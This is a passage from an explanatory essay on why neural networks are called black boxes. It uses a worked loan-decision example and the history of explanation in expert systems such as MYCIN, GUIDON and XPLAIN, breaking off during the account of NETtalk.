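# Why neural networks were called black boxes, and what it means for an AI agent to explain its decisions

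## Rules, neural networks and the meaning of "black box"

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic on a large set of stored numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers by adjusting them until the outputs match a collection of examples. Image classifiers, chatbots and most current AI agents (programs that pursue a task through a series of actions) work this way. Neural networks have a reputation as black boxes, meaning systems whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose workings people do not understand. Older AI programs consisted of rules that people had written, and they could print out the rules behind a result. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people.

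In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine someone who asks a bank why it turned down a loan and hears that the algorithm returned a "no". That is a kind of reason, they argue, but it explains about as much as "because I said so" explains to a child who wants more candy. A lending decision small enough to work through by hand shows where rules and networks differ.

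### A decision written as a rule

An if-then rule has a list of conditions and a consequence that follows when all of them hold. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning*, an article for the French data protection authority, give a simple example. A developer wants to tell photos of giraffes from photos of cats and knows that giraffes have longer necks. In a set of labelled photos, the neck takes up more than 30% of the body in 97% of the giraffes and 5% of the cats. So the developer writes a rule that returns "giraffe" if the neck is above 30% and "cat" otherwise. On new photos the rule is right 93% of the time. It makes mistakes, but anyone who knows the rule can see why it labelled a given photo a giraffe.

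Now suppose a bank records three facts about each applicant, each as 0 or 1: steady income (I), large debt (D) and missed payments (M). It approves a loan if there are no missed payments and there is either steady income or no large debt. In strict if-then form:

- IF no missed payments AND steady income THEN approve.
- IF no missed payments AND no large debt THEN approve.
- Otherwise refuse.

An applicant with no steady income, a large debt and a clean payment record (I = 0, D = 1, M = 0) fails both approval rules, one because of the missing income and the other because of the debt, so the bank refuses the loan. A loan officer can give those two failures as the explanation, and the applicant also learns that either having a steady income or not having a large debt would have changed the result. A model is interpretable if a person can follow it directly like this, without a second tool to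 explain it.

### The same decision computed by a network

A neural network computes its results using many small elements called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function (Stein and Raidl, 2026, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*). A common activation function leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The neurons between the input and the output are called hidden units.

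The bank's decision needs only two hidden units, h1 and h2:

h1 = max(0, 2I − D − M + 2)

h2 = max(0, I + M)

score = h1 − h2 − 1.5

The bank approves the application if the score is above 0. The cut-off is max(0, …). h1 counts for the applicant and h2 counts against, and h1 must outweigh h2 by more than 1.5 for approval. The network has eleven weights and biases, including two that are zero.

| I | D | M | Rule | h1 | h2 | Score | Network |
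|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | approve | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | approve | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | refuse | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | refuse |

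The rule and the network give the same answer in all eight possible combinations of the three yes-or-no facts. Someone who could only submit applications and read the replies therefore couldn't tell which of the two the bank was using.

For the applicant above, h1 = max(0, 0 − 1 − 0 + 2) = 1 and h2 = max(0, 0 + 0) = 0, so the score is 1 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the bank refuses. Every step is visible, but the steps are not reasons in the way the failed conditions were. They only add up to a total that is half a point too low. The debt appears as the −1 in the first sum. The missing income appears only as a zero, even though it matters just as much, since changing either fact would raise the score to 0.5.

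Income also enters both h1, which counts towards approval, with a weight of 2, and h2, which counts against it, with a weight of 1. So no single weight shows how income affects a decision. A reader has to follow both routes and combine their effects, which takes little arithmetic in a network this small but much more in a large one.

The network also handles missed payments differently from the rule. Under the rule, an applicant with missed payments is refused whatever their income. The network has no such bar. An applicant with missed payments scores at most −0.5, with a steady income and no large debt, and is refused only because that score is too low. If the weight of income in h1 were raised from 2 to 3, that applicant would get the loan.

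(In these eight cases neither sum drops below zero, so the cut-off never acts. Larger networks depend on it, because it allows a unit to respond to some inputs and put out nothing for the rest, which a plain weighted sum cannot do.)

### How training sets the weights

The weights above are round numbers that make for easy arithmetic. In practice nobody picks them. In supervised learning, the kind of training that Stein and Raidl analyse, developers begin with cases whose right answers they know: for the bank, past applications with the correct decision attached. They fix the architecture, meaning how many neurons there are, in what layers and with which activation function, and they start the weights at random values. A loss function measures how far an output lies from the known answer; one common choice is the square of the difference. Gradient descent, the basis of the most common training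 algorithms, then finds for each weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

Suppose the loan network were finished except that its last constant stood at 0 instead of −1.5. The applicant with a large debt and no income would score 1, an approval. If the training data record a refusal as −1, the loss is (1 − (−1))² = 4, and its slope with respect to the constant is 2 × (1 − (−1)) = 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the constant moves from 0 to −0.4. That change alone lowers the score to 0.6 and the loss to 2.56. In a real run, the other weights change in the same step, and training goes through the examples many times. No one writes down a policy on debt or income at any stage. Developers test the trained network on cases they held back from training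 and accept it if it does well.

Training is itself hard to understand, even for designers who can watch every stage of it. Stein and Raidl attribute this partly to feedback, because the step for each weight depends on the current values of the others, which are also changing, and partly to the starting values. They cite experiments by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio in which two ways of drawing the initial weights, differing only in the parameters of the distribution, led to test errors up to 12% apart. In other work they cite, a network learned a task from one starting scheme but failed to converge from another.

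A network may therefore be hard to understand in two ways. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) uses Anders Søgaard's names for them. Training opacity means experts cannot tell, on inspection, how the data led to the network's weights. Inference opacity means they cannot tell why the network gives a particular output for a given input. Most of the research and most complaints about black boxes concern inference opacity.

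### In what sense a network is a black box

The phrase "black box" comes from 1940s electrical engineering. An engineer has a sealed box with input and output terminals, and has to work out what is inside without opening it. The engineer can apply any voltage to the input and measure the output. Even unlimited testing may not reveal the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same record of inputs and outputs, as the loan rule and the loan network do.

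A neural network is not sealed in this way, because its developer can open the file, read every weight and repeat every multiplication that led to an output. Outsiders can do the same if the developer publishes the weights. But a reader doesn't know what the numbers mean. Berkouk and colleagues explain that people call a network a black box because its computation is a very long sequence of elementary operations with no direct connection to its developers' own ideas about the task. The giraffe rule uses neck length, which its author chose for a reason. The network with which Geoffrey Hinton's team won over the field of image recognition in 2012 had 60 million parameters, and nobody had assigned any of them to a feature such as neck length.

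Access to a network's weights, then, does not by itself make the network understandable. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the global politics of AI, goes further and calls opacity intrinsic to the mathematics of these systems, since a person with all the weights and the full architecture may still not find the causal path behind a particular output. This is a fair description of how hard it is to read a large network, but it does not show that the path is impossible to find. In some networks, such as the eleven-number loan network, it can be found quickly.

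### Three sources of opacity

People who complain of a black box may have quite different obstacles in mind. Jenna Burrell separated three of them in 2016, and Besold and Uckelman restate her list:

- Secrecy: a company or a state conceals how a system works, to protect itself and sometimes to deceive.
- Technical illiteracy: reading and writing code is a specialist skill, and many of the people whom a system affects do not have it.
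- Scale and form: the model comes from mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions, which does not match the scale of human reasoning or the way people attach meaning to things.

Any of these could keep the refused applicant from understanding the decision. If the bank keeps its lending rule secret, even that short, readable rule is a black box to her. If it publishes the network's three formulas, she may never have seen an expression like max(0, …), though she could learn to read it in an afternoon. If the network had 60 million numbers instead of eleven, that lesson would no longer help. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses this last case, in which some people who are competent to understand a machine in principle cannot do so in practice because it has too many connections and weights for a person to go through.

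*Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* recommends better regulation and education to address secrecy and illiteracy, but treats the remaining source, scale, as inherent to machine learning. Besold and Uckelman think explanation facilities can address both scale and illiteracy. They consider secrecy harder to solve, since in some cases nobody wants to solve it. The disagreement over scale is smaller than it looks, because a tool that describes a large model in simpler terms may well help the person using it without making the model itself any simpler.

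An applicant cannot easily tell whether an organisation is unable to explain a decision or unwilling to, so a reluctant organisation can blame the mathematics. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) acknowledges that optimisation often produces complicated and non-intuitive relationships between inputs and outputs. It still advises against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, because they can help decision-makers avoid accountability. A bank that cannot explain its model's weights can still disclose the goal it gave the system and the data it used for training, either of which would be very useful to outsiders.

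Rule-based systems are not always as easy to explain as the loan example suggests. French law requires administrations that use algorithms in individual decisions to be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked. Berkouk and colleagues cite a 2023 report on administrations that could not do this even for plain rule systems that calculate benefits. The code was decades old, and programmers had kept adding to it as the legislation changed. This problem fits awkwardly into Burrell's list, because it came from how organisations maintain their programs.

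### Explaining a model, explaining a decision, justifying it

An explanation can describe how a whole model treats cases in general, or it can give the reasons for a particular decision. The bank's full lending rule explains the model, while "no steady income and a large debt" explains one decision. Hatherley and colleagues note that a user of a medical diagnostic system may want to know its overall logic or why it classified a particular skin lesion as malignant. Besold and Uckelman point out that before a decision there is normally only the mechanism to explain, whereas afterwards a person can ask about both the mechanism and the decision.

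A justification is a reason why a decision or a rule is right, as distinct from an account of how it came about. This distinction matters under any of the competing definitions of "explanation" that researchers use. Hatherley and colleagues accept it from the critics they are answering. On this view, even an exact replica of a model's reasoning would not be enough to show that a doctor ought to accept the output. Similarly, the refused applicant can have the complete account, whether as a rule's conditions or a network's sums, and still ask why a bank should turn away someone who has never missed a payment. An answer would have to draw on something that neither the rule nor the network contains, such as the bank's records of who repaid.

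## Rule-based programs that explained themselves, 1970s and 1980s

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a specialist field by applying rules gathered from human experts. One of the best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and later on meningitis. A doctor typed in answers to its questions about a patient, and MYCIN worked out which organisms were probably responsible and recommended drugs against them. The doctor could also ask why it needed a fact or how it had reached a conclusion, and it handled those questions well. But it could not explain why a rule was right, which the refused loan applicant also still wanted to know.

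MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), edited by Buchanan and Shortliffe, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule MYCIN was working on in LISP, the language the system was written in. At their weekly meetings, the team realised that showing the rule in English would help justify a question to a doctor. Randall Davis then developed the command into two, WHY and HOW.

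### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program could put its own rules into English. The team wrote every rule using a library of 60 basic elements, including ones that test whether a property has a certain value, join several tests together, or record a conclusion. Rule 009, for example, has two tests and one conclusion: if the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.8, that it is Neisseria. Each element had an English template with blanks that the program filled in, so a new rule made of the standard elements needed no explanatory text of its own.

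MYCIN worked backwards from goals, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it tried each rule that drew a conclusion about identity in turn. If a rule depended on something still unknown, such as the broader category of the organism, MYCIN made finding that out a new goal and tried the rules for it. It asked the doctor for facts that no rule could supply, such as the result of the Gram stain. In the loan example, a program working this way would start with the goal of deciding whether to approve the loan, try the first approval rule and ask whether the applicant had missed any payments.

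The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. If the conditions are themselves uncertain, the rule counts for less. When two pieces of evidence with positive factors x and y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them like this:

combined factor = x + y(1 − x)

In one MYCIN consultation, E. coli started with a certainty factor of 0.3, based on the doctor's own answer. Rule 021 raised it to 0.47, Rule 084 to 0.55 and Rule 003 to 0.74. Rule 003 carries a factor of 0.9, but by the formula it contributed only about 0.42 (0.55 + 0.42 × 0.45 ≈ 0.74) because its conditions were uncertain. The factors are not probabilities of rival answers, since MYCIN also gave Bacteroides 0.7 for the same organism, and the two factors add up to far more than 1.

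As MYCIN ran, it built a trace, a record of the steps it took to reach a result. Scott and colleagues call this trace the history tree. Each node represents a goal and lists the questions MYCIN asked and the rules it tried in pursuing that goal, including whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. When a rule gave rise to a new goal, MYCIN added it below the old one.

### WHY and HOW

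In one of the printed consultations, about an organism from a blood culture, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering.

The program moves up the history tree from the current goal to the one above it, which is to determine the organism's category. Rule 037 links the two goals. Because a bare WHY could mean several things, MYCIN first prints its interpretation of the question. It then prints the higher goal and the rule, separating the conditions it has already established from the one still open. It has established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. The open condition is that the patient did not catch it in hospital. If that is true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae,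 a large family of bacteria that includes E. coli. MYCIN ends by printing the rule's second conclusion, which is weak evidence (0.1) for a different organism.

The doctor types WHY again, and the program moves up one more level. It needs the category to identify the organism using Rule 003, which compares the organism with known members of its category and gives 0.9 to those that match. The English is clumsy because a template produced it. For example, the organism and the known member have to agree in their "air conformation".

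HOW moves down the tree instead. The conditions in MYCIN's first answer are numbered, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established that the organism was facultative. MYCIN looks up that goal, finds that Rule 027 succeeded, and prints the rule number and the figures it gave, 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). The doctor then types HOW 1.1 to ask about the Gram stain. That node has no rules, only question 11, so MYCIN replies that the doctor supplied the answer. Every chain of HOW questions ends either at a rule or at something the user typed.

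MYCIN printed the same rules that it ran, so its explanation of a rule always matched the rule. Its account of how it used the rules was less certain to be accurate. Scott and colleagues built their own knowledge of the rule interpreter, the part that decides which rule to try next, into a set of routines that each answered one type of question. They did not try to make the program read the interpreter's code. If a programmer had changed the interpreter and forgotten to update those routines, MYCIN could have printed the correct rules but described their use incorrectly.

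MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. A trace records only what happened, so the program first searched for all the rules that could have produced the conclusion and then checked why each had not. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found only one such rule, Rule 033, which requires a round organism. MYCIN had already determined that this condition was false, so it had never tried the rule. The doctor could then ask why the organism was not round. MYCIN replied that it was definitely a rod, which excluded every other shape. In another case the program had skipped a rule because using it would have meant reasoning in a circle, and it offered to print the whole circle.

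The two failed rules in the loan example give an answer of the same kind. The loan network has no list of rules to search, because the same sums produce approvals and refusals alike. (Researchers later tried to recover lists of this kind by extracting rules from trained networks.)

### Why the builders thought doctors needed explanations

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives several overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself. The system's builders need to find errors, and its users may want to learn from it. In medicine, the most important reason is that doctors are morally and legally responsible for the results of acting on a program's advice, so they have to understand why the advice is appropriate and sometimes need persuading.

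*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the quality of the program's advice on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods had chosen from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

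| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, with 52 acceptable ratings to the best specialist's 50, and its prescriptions covered every treatable organism that turned out to be present. The sample is too small to show that MYCIN was better than that specialist, but it does show that their performance was comparable. The evaluators saw only the prescriptions, so the study provides no evidence about MYCIN's explanations.

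The evaluation of MYCIN's recommendations is indirect evidence that doctors needed explanations. In one case, four evaluators would have prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, but the other four would have added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. When experts disagree this much, a doctor cannot check a recommendation against an agreed answer and has to look at the reasons for it.

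Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 doctors what they would want from such a program. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and 61 were Stanford faculty and local doctors who had not. They rated fifteen requirements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain decisions on diagnosis and treatment scored highest, at 1.42, ahead of being portable and available at any time, at 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, and never making an error in treatment scored −0.25. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a dogmatic program however accurate it was.

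The ranking was much the same across groups of doctors, and it did not change after the course. But almost all the respondents had links to a university, and only 41% of the doctors approached outside the course replied. The survey also recorded what doctors said they would want from programs most of them had never used, so it cannot show that explanations would have led them to use a program or to make better decisions with it. That remained untested because MYCIN never went into routine clinical use.

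### What the trace left out

William Clancey, one of the designers of MYCIN's explanations, tried to reuse them in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), he reports his surprise at how little the explanations could help students, even though MYCIN's rules came from experts.

His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under 8. Doctors avoid the drug at that age because it binds to developing bone and permanently stains the teeth. MYCIN could print the rule and show where it had used it, but the program did not contain this reason.

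Leaving out the reason did no harm to ordinary advice, since the reason is the same for every child, but it matters in unusual cases. Clancey points out that a doctor treating a child with a life-threatening infection may have to accept stained teeth and prescribe the drug anyway. The doctor can break the rule deliberately because he or she knows its purpose, but MYCIN had no basis for doing so. Clancey also describes patients in the San Francisco Bay Area with a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried the organism to them. Someone who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of this, but a rule based only on where the patient has been will miss it.

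When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or gave slow and tentative rationalisations. Clancey concludes that experts stop going through the intermediate steps of reasoning because those steps almost never change from one patient to the next. Asking an expert for a rule is therefore a poor way to learn the reasons behind it.

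The certainty factors had the same problem. Clancey found that in the causal rules they generally mixed likelihood with judgments of cost and benefit, although they looked like measures of evidence. A dangerous organism could get a higher factor because it was important to consider when choosing drugs. A doctor who read 0.4 in an explanation could not tell how much of it was due to the evidence and how much to the danger.

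The order of MYCIN's questions could also be misleading. Rule 535 concerns patients with alcoholism and Rule 543 concerns patients taking steroids, and both bear on which bacteria may be causing meningitis. MYCIN tried these rules in numerical order, and they were numbered in the order people had entered them into the system. It asked about alcohol before steroids because Rule 535 had been entered first, but a student who saw this might look for a medical reason.

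The order of the conditions within a rule, however, was often deliberate. The alcoholism rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks the condition about alcohol, so that MYCIN does not ask whether a small child drinks. In a printed explanation, the age condition looks like one more piece of medical evidence. The trace accurately showed both meaningless and deliberate ordering, but a reader had no way to tell them apart.

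### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey proposed that a full explanation needs three kinds of knowledge besides the rule. He worked them out for Rule 543, the steroids rule. Its first three conditions are that the patient has meningitis, that the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and that the infection is bacterial. If the patient is also taking corticosteroids, the rule gives factors of 0.4 for E. coli and 0.2 for Klebsiella, then lists a third organism.

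| Kind of knowledge | What it explains | In the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Why consider this now? | Look for facts that widen the range of possible causes |
| Structure | How does the strategy find this rule? | Steroids are one thing that weakens a patient's defences; the listed organisms are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis |
| Support | Why is the rule right? | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

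MYCIN contained the rule itself and little of the rest. The first three conditions of the steroids rule are strategy, because they help set the order in which the program pursues its goals. Only the last condition is evidence about the organism. The rules' uniform format made it hard to see that their parts did different jobs.

Clancey notes that an explanation of the tetracycline rule could keep adding support knowledge down to the theory of chemical bonds. He argues that, in practice, people are satisfied when an explanation reaches something they already understand. Most readers accept stained teeth as a reason not to give a child a drug, and nobody needs to be told why people dislike black teeth. The right length of an explanation therefore depends on who receives it, so a fixed record of reasoning could not be the right explanation for everyone.

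He and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's medical knowledge as a new program, NEOMYCIN, which kept the diagnostic strategy separate from the medical facts. One of its strategic rules is to pursue any unusual causes of a disease, whatever the disease is. The work took many hours with the people who had written the original rules, who had to help untangle what each condition in a rule was for.

### Keeping the designer's reasons

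William Swartout ran into the same difficulty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. He describes his solution in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) and at greater length in *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983).

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the existing digitalis program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. When one asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program could not have given that answer. When a user asked why it was asking for the blood calcium level, it replied that it was trying to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that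 it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. Swartout remarks that a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for, and that a program can likewise run without containing the reasons for its steps.

Those reasons had existed once, in the mind of the programmer. Swartout's idea was to have a computer write the advisory program and keep a record of why it wrote each part. The system he built to do this, XPLAIN, starts with two stores of knowledge. The domain model contains facts about causes. Low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis can each make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles are general methods, and the one for anticipating a drug's toxic effects has three parts:

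- Goal: anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- Rationale: some finding in the patient causes a dangerous change that more of the drug would also cause.
- Method: if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise keep it the same.

XPLAIN searches the domain model for anything that fits the rationale. Both low potassium and high calcium fit. For each match, it fills in the blanks of the method to produce a specific step, such as reducing the dose if potassium is low. It keeps breaking these steps down until it reaches operations the computer can carry out directly. The record of this process is a tree with the general aim of administering digitalis at the top and the finished code at the bottom.

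When the finished advisor asks for the potassium level and the doctor types "why", XPLAIN uses that tree to answer. It first states the goal, which is to anticipate toxicity. It then gives the rationale with the blanks filled in, that low potassium can lead to a dangerous change in heart rhythm by the same route as too much digitalis. Last, it says that it will reduce the dose if potassium is low, which is the method. If the next question is about calcium, the answer is shorter and notes the similarity to potassium.

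Writing down the reasons also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, as something that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, and it multiplied the dose by 0.67. Myxedema did not fit the rationale in the new system. Swartout checked the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so the drug builds up. The program needed to account for this in a different part of the calculation. A trace of the old program would have accurately shown the multiplication by 0.67 without revealing the mistake.

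XPLAIN could justify its advice only with the knowledge its builders had put in. In one example, it cuts a dose from 0.25 to 0.20 because of high calcium, and it can print the formula, 0.25 × 0.8. The printed explanation labels 0.8 as the reduction constant for calcium but does not say why the constant has that value. Swartout had also rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program, but not all of it, and people first had to set out the medical facts and methods in a suitable form.

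Swartout considered whether a system could work backward from a finished program to the principles behind it. This was attractive because it might explain programs written without explanation in mind. But such a system would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN, and it would have to guess which principle lay behind a piece of code when several could have produced it. He thought it better to record the reasons at the start.

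### An explanation separate from the reasoning

In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992), Michael Wick and William Thompson dropped the assumption that an explanation has to follow the program's own steps. They argued that a trace of those steps mostly suits the engineers who maintain a system. An explanation for users may need to rearrange the line of reasoning substantially and include knowledge that the program did not use. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, with its own program to solve it. This explainer takes the conclusion and facts about the case, then uses its own knowledge of the subject to construct an argument from the facts to the conclusion.

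This is an early form of post-hoc explanation, which is produced after a decision by a separate method from the one that made it. Clancey had already tried something similar on a small scale, with a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program explained that alcoholism can allow organisms from the throat and mouth to get into the lungs, and that it weakens the patient's defences. MYCIN had used none of this when it applied the rule, since it only matched a condition and recorded a conclusion.

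Separating the explanation from the program's reasoning allows the explanation to suit its reader. It can leave out bookkeeping and dead ends, and it can include causes that would only slow the program down. Clancey thought it would often be a mistake to force these causes into the program's reasoning. Doctors use them to check that a diagnosis makes sense or to deal with a surprising symptom, but in ordinary cases they go more directly from the evidence to the likely disease. If a program did the same, its explanation would need to include causes it hadn't used in its reasoning.

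A reconstructive explainer may give reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. Suppose a student asks one why MYCIN raised alcoholism before steroids. Drawing on extensive medical knowledge, the explainer might answer that alcoholism is the more common risk factor. That would be a sensible reason to ask about it first, but the actual reason was the numbering of the rules. The answer is plausible, because it sounds convincing, but not faithful, because it does not report what produced the behaviour. Programs that explain plans of action involve the same choice between describing what they did and making it sound sensible.

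An unfaithful explanation does the most damage when the program is wrong. If MYCIN reached a conclusion through a faulty rule, its trace would show that rule, and an expert might spot the fault. A separate explainer might produce a plausible argument for the same conclusion and hide the fault. Failure to produce an argument would be a useful warning, but users can't count on it, especially if the explainer has enough general knowledge to support almost any conclusion.

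An explanation's faithfulness may matter less in teaching. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey reports that research had discredited this explanation but that it was still a good way to remember the fact. But a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs to know what it was based on.

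Ten years after his original critique, Clancey revised some of it in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993). He still thought the division into strategy, structure and support held up, but he no longer saw a rule's support as objective proof that the rule was correct. He called it a design rationale, a record of why people had written the rule and what had been wrong with the previous version. A rule can have several such rationales, and which one is useful can depend on the circumstances. This also limits what one can expect from XPLAIN, because the reasons it stored were its designers' and could be mistaken.

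In 1975 he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought a better label would have described the rules as the team's representations of what three particular doctors knew. He had also come to think that whether a system is a "glass box", open to view, depends on its users as well as its design. If he could start again, he wrote, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to defeat it by finding patients in the clinic on whom it failed and explaining why.

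## How neural networks came to be called black boxes, 1986 to 2000

MYCIN could print the rules behind its advice because people had typed them in. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams drew wide attention to backpropagation, a way of training networks with hidden units from examples alone. Within a few years such networks could pronounce English text and steer a van, although nobody had given them rules for either task. Their developers could not readily explain why a network had produced a particular output. Critics began to call the networks black boxes, and some researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks.

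Gradient descent needs to know how much each weight contributes to the error. For a weight that feeds an output unit this is easy to work out, because the training data give the right output. Hidden units have no right answers of their own. Backpropagation starts with the errors at the outputs and works backwards, giving each hidden unit a share:

error signal of a hidden unit = slope of its activation function × sum of (error signal of each unit it feeds × connecting weight)

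The training data therefore determine what the outputs should be, but nobody decides what any hidden unit should respond to.

### Why there was no rule to print

The loan network has no rule for a WHY command to print, but a little algebra produces something almost as good. Since the cut-off never acts in this network, one can substitute both sums into the score:

score = (2I − D − M + 2) − (I + M) − 1.5 = I − D − 2M + 0.5

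A loan officer could use this scorecard. Every applicant starts with half a point. A steady income adds 1, a large debt takes away 1 and missed payments take away 2. The refused applicant has a large debt and no steady income, which leaves −0.5.

In larger networks, the cut-off switches some hidden units off. Each pattern of on and off units has its own formula, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Two units allow up to four, and 80 allow up to about 1.2 × 10²⁴. An analyst can still take one applicant, see which units are on and multiply out the formula for that case, but the next applicant may switch on different units and need a different formula.

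Training also does not lead to a single set of weights. Here is another network for the same decision:

g1 = max(0, I − D + 1)

g2 = max(0, M)

score = g1 − 2 × g2 − 0.5

It multiplies out to the same formula, so it gives every applicant the same score as the original network, but its hidden units are much easier to describe. One weighs income against debt, and the other records missed payments. In the original network, h2 adds income to missed payments, a combination bankers have no name for. Training corrects only errors in the outputs, so it does not favour the tidier network, and which one it produces can depend on the random starting weights.

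### Concepts spread over many units

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways a network can represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit, as missed payments do in the tidier loan network. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

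They wanted distributed representations because these make a network generalise. Suppose a network represents chimpanzees and gorillas by similar patterns and then learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights leading out of the active units. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions also rises. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes confine the fact to the part of the pattern that distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes. A network with one unit per animal would need an extra mechanism to generalise this way.

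The same overlap makes the network hard to interpret. Hinton and colleagues explain that a pattern exists only while it is active. At other times, the network's connection strengths hold what it needs to recreate the pattern. Each connection also helps to store many other patterns, so nobody can point to where a particular memory is stored. They grant that local units make it easier for a network's builder to know what its parts represent, but warn that this understanding can be illusory if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of influences.

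Paul Smolensky generalized this in 1988. He argued that the units of such a network operate below the level of the concepts people use, and that an exact account of the network has to use numbers and equations. On his view, descriptions in ordinary concepts, including if-then rules, are only approximately true. The loan network is an exception, since the bank's rule matches it in all eight cases. For large networks, though, his argument was a serious reason to doubt that a MYCIN-style answer existed.

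Even people who built networks by hand did not always understand them. Before backpropagation became popular, Rumelhart and James McClelland built models through long hours of tinkering. "We didn't understand why they worked or why they didn't work", Rumelhart said, as quoted in The Conversation.

### What NETtalk's hidden units did

In the 1980s, commercial speech programs such as DECtalk stored the pronunciations of common and irregular words in a table and applied written rules to the rest. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a neural network that did the same job without a table or written rules. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the speech sound of the middle one. The standard version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's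 recorded speech, it chose the right sound 95% of the time. It scored 78% on a further 439 words from the same child, so it had not merely memorised its examples.

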